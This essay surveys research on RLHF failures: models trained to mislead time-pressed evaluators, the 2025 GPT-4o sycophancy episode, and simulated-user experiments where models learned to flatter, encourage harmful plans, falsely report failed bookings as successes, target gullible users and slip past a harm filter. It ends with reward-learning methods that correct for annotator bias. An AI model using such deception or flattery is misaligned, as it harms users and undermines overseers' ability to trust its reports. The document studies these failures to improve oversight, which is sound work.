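At a typical speed of about 240 words a minute, an average QuALITY passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so a reader with three minutes can get through about a fifth of it. Even before RLHF, readers were wrong on more than 40% of two-option questions.

In Xing's formula, the log-odds of a choice are η + βΔ, where η is the default pull, Δ is the real difference between the options, and β is the attention paid to that difference. Evaluators with little time have a low β, so η has more influence on their decision, which helps explain why haste leaves them open to persuasion. Training can increase η by making an argument more persuasive, as on the reading task. It can also reduce β by making errors harder to find, as with the tangled programs. The false approval rates imply that RLHF raised the log-odds of approving a wrong output by about 1.0 in both reading settings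 and 0.8 in programming.

Wen and colleagues never varied the time limit, so we don't know how much it contributed. The limit applied only to the final evaluation, not to the judgements behind the task-specific reward model. With fifteen minutes, readers might have caught most of the invented quotations, or they might still have believed the same misleading arguments. The experiment with machine-written summaries that Casper and colleagues cite shows that extra time doesn't guarantee accuracy.

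Hasty judgements are common outside the laboratory. *DxHF* (2025), which presents an interface for annotators, describes comparing long texts as hard enough to cause omissions and biases, and notes that some crowdworkers rush. Developers also use ratings from sites like Chatbot Arena to train and advertise models. Wen and colleagues point out that the untrained, anonymous users of these sites may spend about a minute on a judgement.

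### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally meant to build on the experiment. They ran the original code for the reading task with the general reward model and reproduced the published pattern, in which training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model released with the original code chose B for 88.5% of questions. A model that always picks the same letter will be right about half the time, however good or bad its arguments are.

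Chandna and colleagues found two problems in the code. The first was that the policy received only the opening of each story, because the code cut stories to fit a limit of 482 tokens, less than a tenth of their average length. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not in about 86–88% of cases.

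The other problem was that both reward models for the reading task scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself. Without any of the story, they could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones.

Under these conditions the policy can't work out most of the answers, and the reward model can't penalise it for being wrong. Training can still make its arguments sound more convincing. Chandna and colleagues therefore think the experiment may be closer to I-Sophistry, even though nobody meant to train a misleading model.

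The control with the oracle reward could not have revealed that the reward model was missing text from the story, because the oracle only compares the answer with a key. The missing text is also another possible reason for a probe to fail on this task, because when a model is guessing about a passage it never received, its internal activity may contain no sign that the answer is false.

### Training with the whole story

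Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 can process only 4,096 tokens at once, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1. They also asked the policy to reason before answering, whereas the original had answered first, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, and the training reward rose with it.

They had changed several things at once, so they also ran an ablation, which undoes one change to see how much it contributed. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the policy's stories and again withheld them from the reward model.

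| Training on the reading task, general reward | Story available during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, Llama 2 | Opening only for the policy, none for the reward model | About 52% → about 50% |
| Ablation, Llama 3.1 and new prompts | Opening only for the policy, none for the reward model | Stayed close to chance |
| Repaired version, Llama 3.1 and new prompts | Full story for both | 49% → 72% |

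The ablation shows that the full story accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. Reward hacking, meaning a rising training reward with falling accuracy, disappeared in the ablation even though the text was still missing. This is evidence against part of the critics' own explanation, since Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking in the original entirely to the missing text. Unless the original decline in accuracy was due to chance, it must also have depended on the older model or its prompts. The decline was small, at 1.8 points, which is equivalent to four or five answers out of 250.

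To detect U-Sophistry, Wen and colleagues look for approval rising out of proportion to accuracy, so it can occur even when accuracy doesn't fall. It could have occurred in the ablation, where accuracy hardly changed, but only a study with human evaluators could show whether the arguments had become more convincing.

### Whether limited information is realistic

Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the reward model's information deliberately, because real evaluators also judge with incomplete information. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen added that the data for the task-specific reward model came from an earlier study whose human judges hadn't seen the whole story either. This reply is partly convincing, because a person with three minutes can't read a long article, and the experiment shows what can happen when a reward model scores arguments it can't check.

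Chandna and colleagues reply that the earlier judges had other help, including a tool that marked which quotations appeared in the story. The reward model had nothing comparable. Shortening the story for the policy is harder to justify, because an evaluator's lack of time is no reason to hide text from the system that has to answer the question. Wen and colleagues defend the shortening as common practice among developers with limited computing power.

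The critics also object that the paper never mentions these limits. An appendix table does omit the story from the inputs for the reading task, but it also omits it for the policy, which saw part of the story. Readers could easily take the omission for shorthand.

At least some readers took the set-up for ordinary RLHF. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how small changes in reward can cause large changes in behaviour, repeats the 9.4-point rise in approval and the 1.8-point fall in correctness. It calls the experiment a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of what a misspecified reward can do.

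### What the evidence still supports

Chandna and colleagues repaired only one of the three settings. They did not retrain the programming model or the reading model that used the task-specific reward. The reward model in that reading setting had the same blind spot. Each run with full stories took about three days on eight high-end graphics processors, which strained an academic budget. They also did not repeat the human study.

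The original human measurements therefore still hold for those particular models. Evaluators who had the passage approved more wrong answers from a model that had trained against a judge who didn't have it. The re-examination casts doubt on how often ordinary training would produce such a model.

The criticism applies less to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The programming reward was also a rule that researchers wrote to imitate evaluators, so this setting never tested a reward model fitted to human judgements.

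Neither side disputes the incentive to mislead. Lang and colleagues' account of deceptive inflation predicts it in theory. Chandna and colleagues accept that it has affected real products, though those products learned from ratings by users rather than annotators, but they think the reported effects are probably much too large. The rise of about 24 points in false approvals on the reading task shows what RLHF can do when the reward model can't check the answer, but it doesn't estimate the effect of RLHF when the reward model can.

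Later work supports parts of the argument. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of replies with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a marketplace benchmark, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). These results don't measure how well people could tell true claims from false ones.

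In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 difficult questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. In a preliminary test, people choosing between two options had got only 47% of the questions right. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, so the experiment measures how easily people can be misled, not whether RLHF teaches models to mislead them.

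When participants never learned the correct answers, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. Jones and colleagues describe the two as equally persuasive. Arguing for the truth helped only when participants were already confident in their own answer. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success. In versions where participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%.

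## The GPT-4o update trained on users' thumbs-up ratings

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. Part of the reward used to train it came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the model told one user that a café selling soggy cereal had potential, although the user had suggested the business as a joke. Their investigation for The New York Times drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

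### The new reward signal

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

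In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It says user feedback can favour agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company reached much the same conclusion. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes retraining the model without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings rather than the other changes.

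The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. The March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, so the rollback didn't end the problem. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

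### How a small reward can reverse a ranking

OpenAI's accounts don't give the weight of each signal, but invented numbers can show how a minor signal changes the outcome. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can write a frank reply or a flattering one.

| Reward | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| User ratings | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 90% primary signal, 10% user ratings | 7.70 | 7.65 |
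| 80% primary signal, 20% user ratings | 7.40 | 7.80 |

The ranking flips once user ratings make up more than a ninth of the total. This small weight is enough because the two replies score almost the same on the primary signal but very differently in user ratings. The table also suggests how changes that look harmless one at a time can do damage together. Two changes that each gave 10% of the weight to users' approval would both pass if OpenAI tested them separately, but combining them would give the flattering reply the higher score.

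Training then magnifies the difference. In the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, optimisation multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^(kΔ), where Δ is the difference in reward and k is the strength of optimisation. Suppose the model initially writes the flattering reply 10% of the time. At k = 5, training on the primary signal alone would cut that to about 1%. Putting 20% of the weight on user ratings would instead raise it to 45%, or to 86% at k = 10.

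### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI checked the update in four ways: offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts, safety evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, and A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version. The offline results generally looked good, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm that malicious users might do with the model.

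The A/B tests, which tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, also looked good. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the replies of the winning version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the fault because it measured much the same approval that training had rewarded. In the example above, users rate the flattering reply 9 and the frank one 5, so a model that flatters more does better in the test.

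OpenAI writes that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to both accounts, the company launched the model because users in the tests had liked it. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision.

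Users also helped expose the problem, since the most vocal complained as soon as the update was out. A thumbs-up applies to a single reply, but a compliment that is pleasant once probably becomes irritating in every answer.

### Users' ratings and annotators' ratings

Researchers already knew that people reward agreement. Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that several commercial assistants were sycophantic, and that in the preference data available then, people were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's views (recounted in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 2026). Annotators have this bias too, but there are reasons to expect it to cause more trouble in users' ratings.

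*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most important difference between feedback from users and feedback from annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average. It has a good deal of information about a user, who has described their situation and may have a stored history with the product, so it can learn which approach works on which sort of person. Annotators who chat with the model are an exception, because they reveal something about themselves in the conversation.

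User ratings still appeal to developers because they cost nothing to collect, they arrive continuously, and a company that improves its ratings may also increase usage of its product. However, a thumbs-up applies to one reply, whereas standard RLHF needs a comparison between two replies to the same prompt, so developers have to use other methods to train on these ratings.

### Simulated users who could be manipulated

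Williams and colleagues tested the possible effects of such training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to be safe, and used a second language model to simulate users and rate the first model's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they trained the first model on the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, then generated new conversations for the next round.

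| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful habit or plan | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistant | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky action | Conversations in which they took the risk and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
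| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. One trained model told a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem that her plan to sell medication from work was clever, and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. The booking assistant is a conversational version of the agent that hides its error messages, because users couldn't see that the booking had failed and based their ratings on what the model told them.

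In these first experiments, every simulated user was gameable: harmful tactics could win a positive rating from them. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for the therapy setting, so they added users who gave the chatbot low ratings for encouraging harmful behaviour. Profiles described the gameable users as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

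Being rare didn't protect gameable users. Suppose they make up 2% of users, and encouragement raises their ratings by 3 points but lowers everyone else's by 3. Encouraging everybody would reduce the average rating by 2.88 points, so training would discourage it. Encouraging only the gameable users would raise the average by 0.06 points, and training would still favor this small gain because no ratings would fall to offset it. A company watching the average would hardly notice the change, although 2% of 500 million weekly users is 10 million people.

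The model learned to target gameable users even when nothing explicitly identified them as gullible. When the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, it learned to target people who liked red. In another version, the opening messages and profiles were identical, so the model had to infer each user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and, because it misjudged some users, in 20% of conversations with the rest.

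Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the harmful behaviour. In many cases scores barely changed even when all the users in training had been gameable, and the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model. The benchmarks contained few of the cues that triggered the behaviour. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason in writing before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

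### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety training into every round, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. It did improve the model's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would have thought the remedy was working.

For the second, they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and veto harmful ones before training. They tried a plain instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the vetoed replies as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but none of the four was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped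 the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. This was harder for the filter to detect, much as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning made shortcuts harder to spot.

No real person took part in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the simulation are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and risky actions tended to turn out well. They argue that the 2% result requires only a few real users to resemble the simulated ones. They also cite the human study by Wen and colleagues, but the later re-examination of that study makes it weaker support than it seemed in 2024.

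The GPT-4o update is better evidence for part of their argument, because it suggests that ratings from real users can push a widely used model towards flattery. It doesn't show that the model singled out susceptible people. OpenAI reports that memory can worsen sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries link these cases to the chatbot's general agreeableness, not to the April update alone.

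### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its two accounts, OpenAI promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- block launches over problems of behaviour, even when A/B tests look good
- give more weight to expert testers, and let volunteers try some updates early
- change its training and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy
- give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is closer to a judgement made after the outcome than a thumbs-up is
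- let users choose between several default personalities
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

The best-documented change is in training. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better), the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early tests on live traffic, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

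Shapira and colleagues propose a related method, which penalises replies that endorse a user's mistaken view. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such replies more common. In the business-plan example it would be 0.4, which cancels the flattering reply's advantage and returns its share to 10%. Both methods depend on a grader that can recognise sycophancy. *GPT-5s Are Alive* welcomes the improvement in GPT-5 but warns that, in the longer term, training against obvious sycophancy will teach models subtler forms. The worry is reasonable, since the booking assistant learned to get around its filter.

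Later work focused on users in distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), an October 2025 update made with help from more than 170 mental health experts reduced undesirable replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in the same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Some users had found GPT-5 cold, and by the end of November users could choose between personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

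Evidence from 2026 is more mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, includes tests for emotional reliance but lists no separate test for sycophancy. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, doesn't include sycophancy among its seven main points either. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy without giving it a heading.

The August update is also relevant to the promise about blocking launches. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the main model's messages complied with policy, down from 96.7% for its predecessor, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model anyway, because tests with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. As in 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a reassuring online test than to a warning from another source,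 but this time the online test measured bad replies rather than whether users liked them.

### How sycophantic models are now

Other companies' AI systems are sycophantic too. In a study published in Science in March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 leading AI systems and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than other people did, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. The researchers also tested the systems on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The systems sided with the poster in 51% of the cases where the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) quotes a typical reply to someone who had left rubbish in a park with no bins, which assured the person that they had done their best.

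In experiments with 2,405 participants, people who talked to a sycophantic system became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship in question. They still rated its replies as higher-quality and more trustworthy, according to The Indian Express' *Why AI that says ‘you’re right’ could be dangerous*.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with and without a paragraph of instructions to put accuracy before agreement. Without the instructions, the model chose the answer that matched the user's stated view in 72–80% of cases on three sets of questions where 50% would be neutral. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer to a factual question, the model ended up correct 59.6% of the time without the instructions and 81.9% with them. When no user was pushing a wrong answer, it did about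 equally well either way on a test of general knowledge. The instructions therefore recovered much of the accuracy lost under pressure.

People liked the accuracy-first version less than the default. In a study where 200 participants discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week, those who had the accuracy-first version rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 and their trust at 3.73, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. Versions instructed to be more sycophantic than the default did not get significantly better ratings, so a company would gain little approval by making its model more sycophantic. In a second study, on writing emails, the final drafts were of similar quality with all the versions.

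Naveed and Fain can't tell whether participants disliked the disagreement or the way the model expressed it, because their instructions changed both. Cheng's team changed only the delivery of the replies, making it more neutral, and the results stayed the same, which suggests that people respond to being told they were right. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so their participants weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers. But a company that chose between the two versions on users' satisfaction alone would have released the one that gives in more easily.

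## Reward learning that allows for annotators' ignorance and bias

Developers can keep the same annotators but interpret their feedback differently. Standard RLHF gives every choice the same rationality parameter β, so a doctor's choice between two medical answers counts as much as a guess by someone who has never heard of the disease. A 2024 workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, proposes adjusting the choice rule for how well an annotator's feedback should match what the annotator values. The adjustment fits into existing training methods and requires nothing new from annotators.

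The proposal attributes much of reward models' tendency to favour length and agreement over accuracy to annotators' lack of knowledge or time. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted rule produced reward models that gave more weight to factuality than those trained with existing methods. This is the right direction, but a reward model that gives factuality more weight must still be able to identify which claims are true.

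### What a lower β changes

Solving the choice rule for the difference in value gives

r_A − r_B = (1/β) ln(p/(1 − p))

where p is the share of annotators who prefer A. Suppose 55% prefer A on an unfamiliar topic. The logarithm is 0.2, so a model that assumes β = 1 infers a difference of 0.2 and treats the answers as nearly equal. If the true β is 0.2, the same split implies a difference of 1.0, which would have produced a 73% majority among annotators with β = 1.

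Differences in annotators' knowledge can explain why reward models undervalue accuracy. Suppose a factual error always makes an answer worse by 1, and half the comparisons concern familiar topics (β = 1) and half concern unfamiliar ones, where annotators choose less reliably (β = 0.2). Annotators prefer the accurate answer 73% of the time on familiar topics and 55% on unfamiliar ones, or 64% overall. A model that assumes β = 1 throughout estimates that an error makes an answer worse by only about 0.58. Annotators can see how long an answer is on any topic, so the model still gives length its full weight.

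The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 100 annotators, a 55% result is compatible with a true share of about 45% to 65%. That range corresponds to a difference in value of −0.2 to 0.6 at β = 1, but −1 to 3 at β = 0.2. Measuring a difference of 1 with the same precision takes about 20 times as many judgements at β = 0.2 as at β = 1.

Developers also need to know β, which they can't work out from the accuracy of the labels alone, because accuracy also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) calculates that, if the quality of answers is normally distributed, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly when β times the spread in quality is 1, and 77.8% when it is 2.

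### A bias needs a term of its own

Changing β can't correct a systematic error. In the earlier example, only 27% of annotators chose the correct answer because the wrong one sounded more confident. The log-odds were −1, so the inferred difference in reward between the correct and wrong answers is −1 at β = 1, −5 at β = 0.2 and −0.2 at β = 5. The wrong answer gets the higher reward at every positive β, and assuming that the annotators know little, which means using a low β, makes the gap larger.

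*Human irrationality* gives the example of a simulated person who plans only a few steps ahead. This person walks to a small reward nearby and never considers a larger one further off. A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

Xing's formula for the log-odds, η + βΔ, has a separate term for bias, η. Developers can estimate it by showing annotators pairs of answers that experts have found equally good, where one answer sounds more confident. Δ is zero for these pairs, so any preference comes from η. If 88% choose the confident answer, η is −2 for the plain one. Subtracting this from the observed log-odds of −1 leaves βΔ = 1, so the correct answer is rated higher. Developers could then estimate β from pairs with a known difference in quality.

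The experts' verdicts are essential because the annotators' choices alone can't show that the two answers were equally good. Developers also have to suspect a bias before they can design a test for it. General protection against noisy labels may not be enough. In simulated control tasks, *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise In Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* found that errors tied to particular features of the behaviour sometimes seriously damaged the performance of a leading noise-robust method.

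### Judging annotators by whether they agree

Many methods estimate reliability from the choices themselves. *Relatively Rational*, another 2024 workshop paper, jointly estimates each annotator's rationality and the values of the items, assuming that all annotators share those values. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates the probability that each label is correct and gives doubtful labels less weight in training. It then repeats the estimate with the updated model.

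Suppose the current model gives A a 70% chance of being better than B, but an annotator picks B. If this annotator is right 90% of the time, the probability that the choice is correct is 0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or 79%. For an annotator who is right 60% of the time, it is 39%. The same choice is therefore about twice as likely to be correct when it comes from the more reliable annotator.

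This method works well against careless annotators whose mistakes are unrelated, but it can backfire when most annotators share a misconception. If seven out of ten are misled by confident wording, the method may learn the majority's view and rate the three who checked the facts as unreliable.

Some methods also allow for annotators who are reliably wrong. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes one version, which replaces β with a number α for each annotator that can be negative. When α is negative, the system reverses that person's answers. But the choice probabilities depend only on α multiplied by the difference in value, so reversing the sign of every α and every value leaves all the predictions unchanged. The data fit equally well whether the annotators are mostly honest or mostly perverse with opposite values. Developers can assume that most are honest, but they can't confirm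 it from the choices.

### Why behaviour can't separate values from errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this ambiguity is far more general. It models a person as a reward function R, for what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes every bias. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

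For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Take an annotator who always chooses the more confident answer:

| What the annotator wants | How the annotator chooses |
|---|---|
| Confident wording | Perfectly rationally |
| Anything but confident wording | By always picking the worst option |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |
| Accuracy | By mistaking confidence for accuracy |

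All four explanations predict the same choices. Observing the person more doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Without further assumptions, any policy the system follows has at least half the worst possible loss under some possible reward function.

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this method picks the wrong explanation when inferring what a person wants from their behaviour. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner (how the person chooses actions) and the reward (what the person wants). Once a program contains the behaviour, a few more lines are enough to label it as exactly what the person wants. A realistic account needs a longer program because it has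 to specify each bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Simplicity also can't distinguish a realistic account from one with both the planner and the reward reversed, because reversing both takes almost no extra code.

The claim about realistic accounts is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. They also concede that program length depends on the programming language, so a contrived language could make the right explanation the shortest. The argument about mirror images is stronger, since any reasonable language can express a minus sign briefly.

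Their poker example shows what other evidence might help. Alice holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. We could determine which goal she has by looking at how she made the decision, if we could tell which parts of her thinking represented the cards and which represented Bob's manner.

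### Assumptions and known answers

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from behaviour alone, and call these normative assumptions. The standard choice rule contains one too, since a positive β means people tend to choose what they value.

Their paper points to several ways to add such assumptions. Owain Evans and colleagues specify a few possible biases in advance, such as short-sighted planning, and infer which of these a person has along with the person's preferences. Another approach starts from a model of people as noisily rational, assumes it is close to correct, and lets the system learn how people depart from that model. A system can also learn people's typical mistakes on tasks where their goals are already known, then apply what it has learned to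 other tasks. Belief models like those of Lang and Forré add an account of what the evaluator thinks happened.

These replies avoid the impossibility result because they use information it leaves out. Known answers seem the most useful, because they can show that an assumed bias is wrong. But the system still has to assume that people make the same mistakes on questions without known answers. This assumption is doubtful for the hardest questions, where developers most need the correction. Hong and colleagues report that Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn general biases from behaviour on similar tasks and found it difficult without prior knowledge.

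### How much a small modelling error matters

Any added assumption will be slightly wrong. When their smoothness condition holds, the limit that Hong and colleagues proved for the expected squared error in the reward is

(2/c) × D

Here D is the average KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model of it, and c measures how sharply choice probabilities respond to changes in the reward. For a single comparison under the standard choice rule, c is at most β²/4. The factor 2/c is therefore at least 8 at β = 1 and at least 200 at β = 0.2, so the guarantee is weaker when annotators know less.

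Hong and colleagues also tested their theory on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The ten people they recorded tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's position from this behaviour. When it assumed near-perfect play, it made large errors, which shrank steadily as the researchers blended more of the players' real behaviour into its model of them. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, and the researchers built the accurate model by imitating the same ten players. Developers rarely have such a model for people whose goals they don't know.

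In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate are more pessimistic. They found that the Boltzmann model tolerates more kinds of error than a model of perfect rationality, but that none of the standard models tolerates a wrong assumption about how much people discount the future. Suppose someone takes 10 now over 15 next year because they value next year's rewards at 60% of today's. A system that assumes 90% will infer that the later reward is worth less than about 11.

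That analysis covered only whether the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly, so a trivial mistake counted as much as a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the size of the error and concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors.

Skalse and Abate also criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same action are numerically close, but the first encourages the action and the second discourages it. Skalse and Abate instead adjust rewards to a common scale and use a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank every policy in the same order. They add that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward fits the data best, which is usually false, and don't establish how often their smoothness condition holds.

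The two sets of results are compatible because Hong and colleagues describe average errors under favourable conditions, whereas Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every reward function the person might have. Reliable prior knowledge about what people want rules out some of those reward functions, which can make a guarantee easier to obtain. A small modelling error may well be harmless for a particular group of annotators, but the theory gives developers no general reason to assume this.

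### Combining several kinds of feedback

One way to limit the damage from unreliable feedback is to combine several kinds of it. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers one reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops, with a separate feedback model for each. It also estimates the uncertainty in the inferred reward.

They deliberately made the feedback models wrong. For comparisons and demonstrations, the system underestimated how noisy the simulated person was. They also added noise to the ratings and misinformed the system about how readily the person would stop it. The table shows the share of performance that remained in two small grid worlds, where an agent has to reach a goal.

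| Misspecified feedback | Used alone | Combined with the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 79% and 25% | 90% and 90% |
| Ratings | 72% and 51% | 100% and 100% |
| Stops | 35% and 22% | 100% and 90% |
| Demonstrations | 19% and 10% | 38% and 50% |
| All four at once | – | 43% and 50% |

Correct feedback of other kinds largely made up for errors in comparisons, ratings or stops, but not for errors in demonstrations. The figures are rough because each averages ten runs and the lower ones vary widely. All the feedback was simulated, and Baur and colleagues note that real feedback may contain systematic biases. An annotator who trusts confident answers will probably favour them in both ratings and comparisons, so the other feedback would repeat the error.

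### People who are still learning what they like

Someone new to film may watch comedies and westerns for months before discovering that they prefer thrillers, but feedback models usually assume that a person's behaviour follows a fixed pattern. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what a system can infer by watching such a person if it sees their choices but not the rewards they see from each one.

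They first assume only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero. The system can then learn which option is best by predicting that the person's latest choice is their favourite. When there is only one kind of decision, the system's total loss is at most 1 more than the person's own. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much better the favourite is than the other options. For example, someone who settles on thrillers stops providing evidence about whether they find westerns nearly as good or unbearable.

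The system can learn more from someone who keeps choosing somewhat at random. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that this person follows the standard choice rule and that their estimates of what they like approach the truth. The system finds the values that would produce the observed share of each choice. If β = 1 and the viewer picks thrillers over comedies 73% of the time in the long run, thrillers are worth 1 more than comedies to that viewer. The early experiments matter less as choices accumulate.

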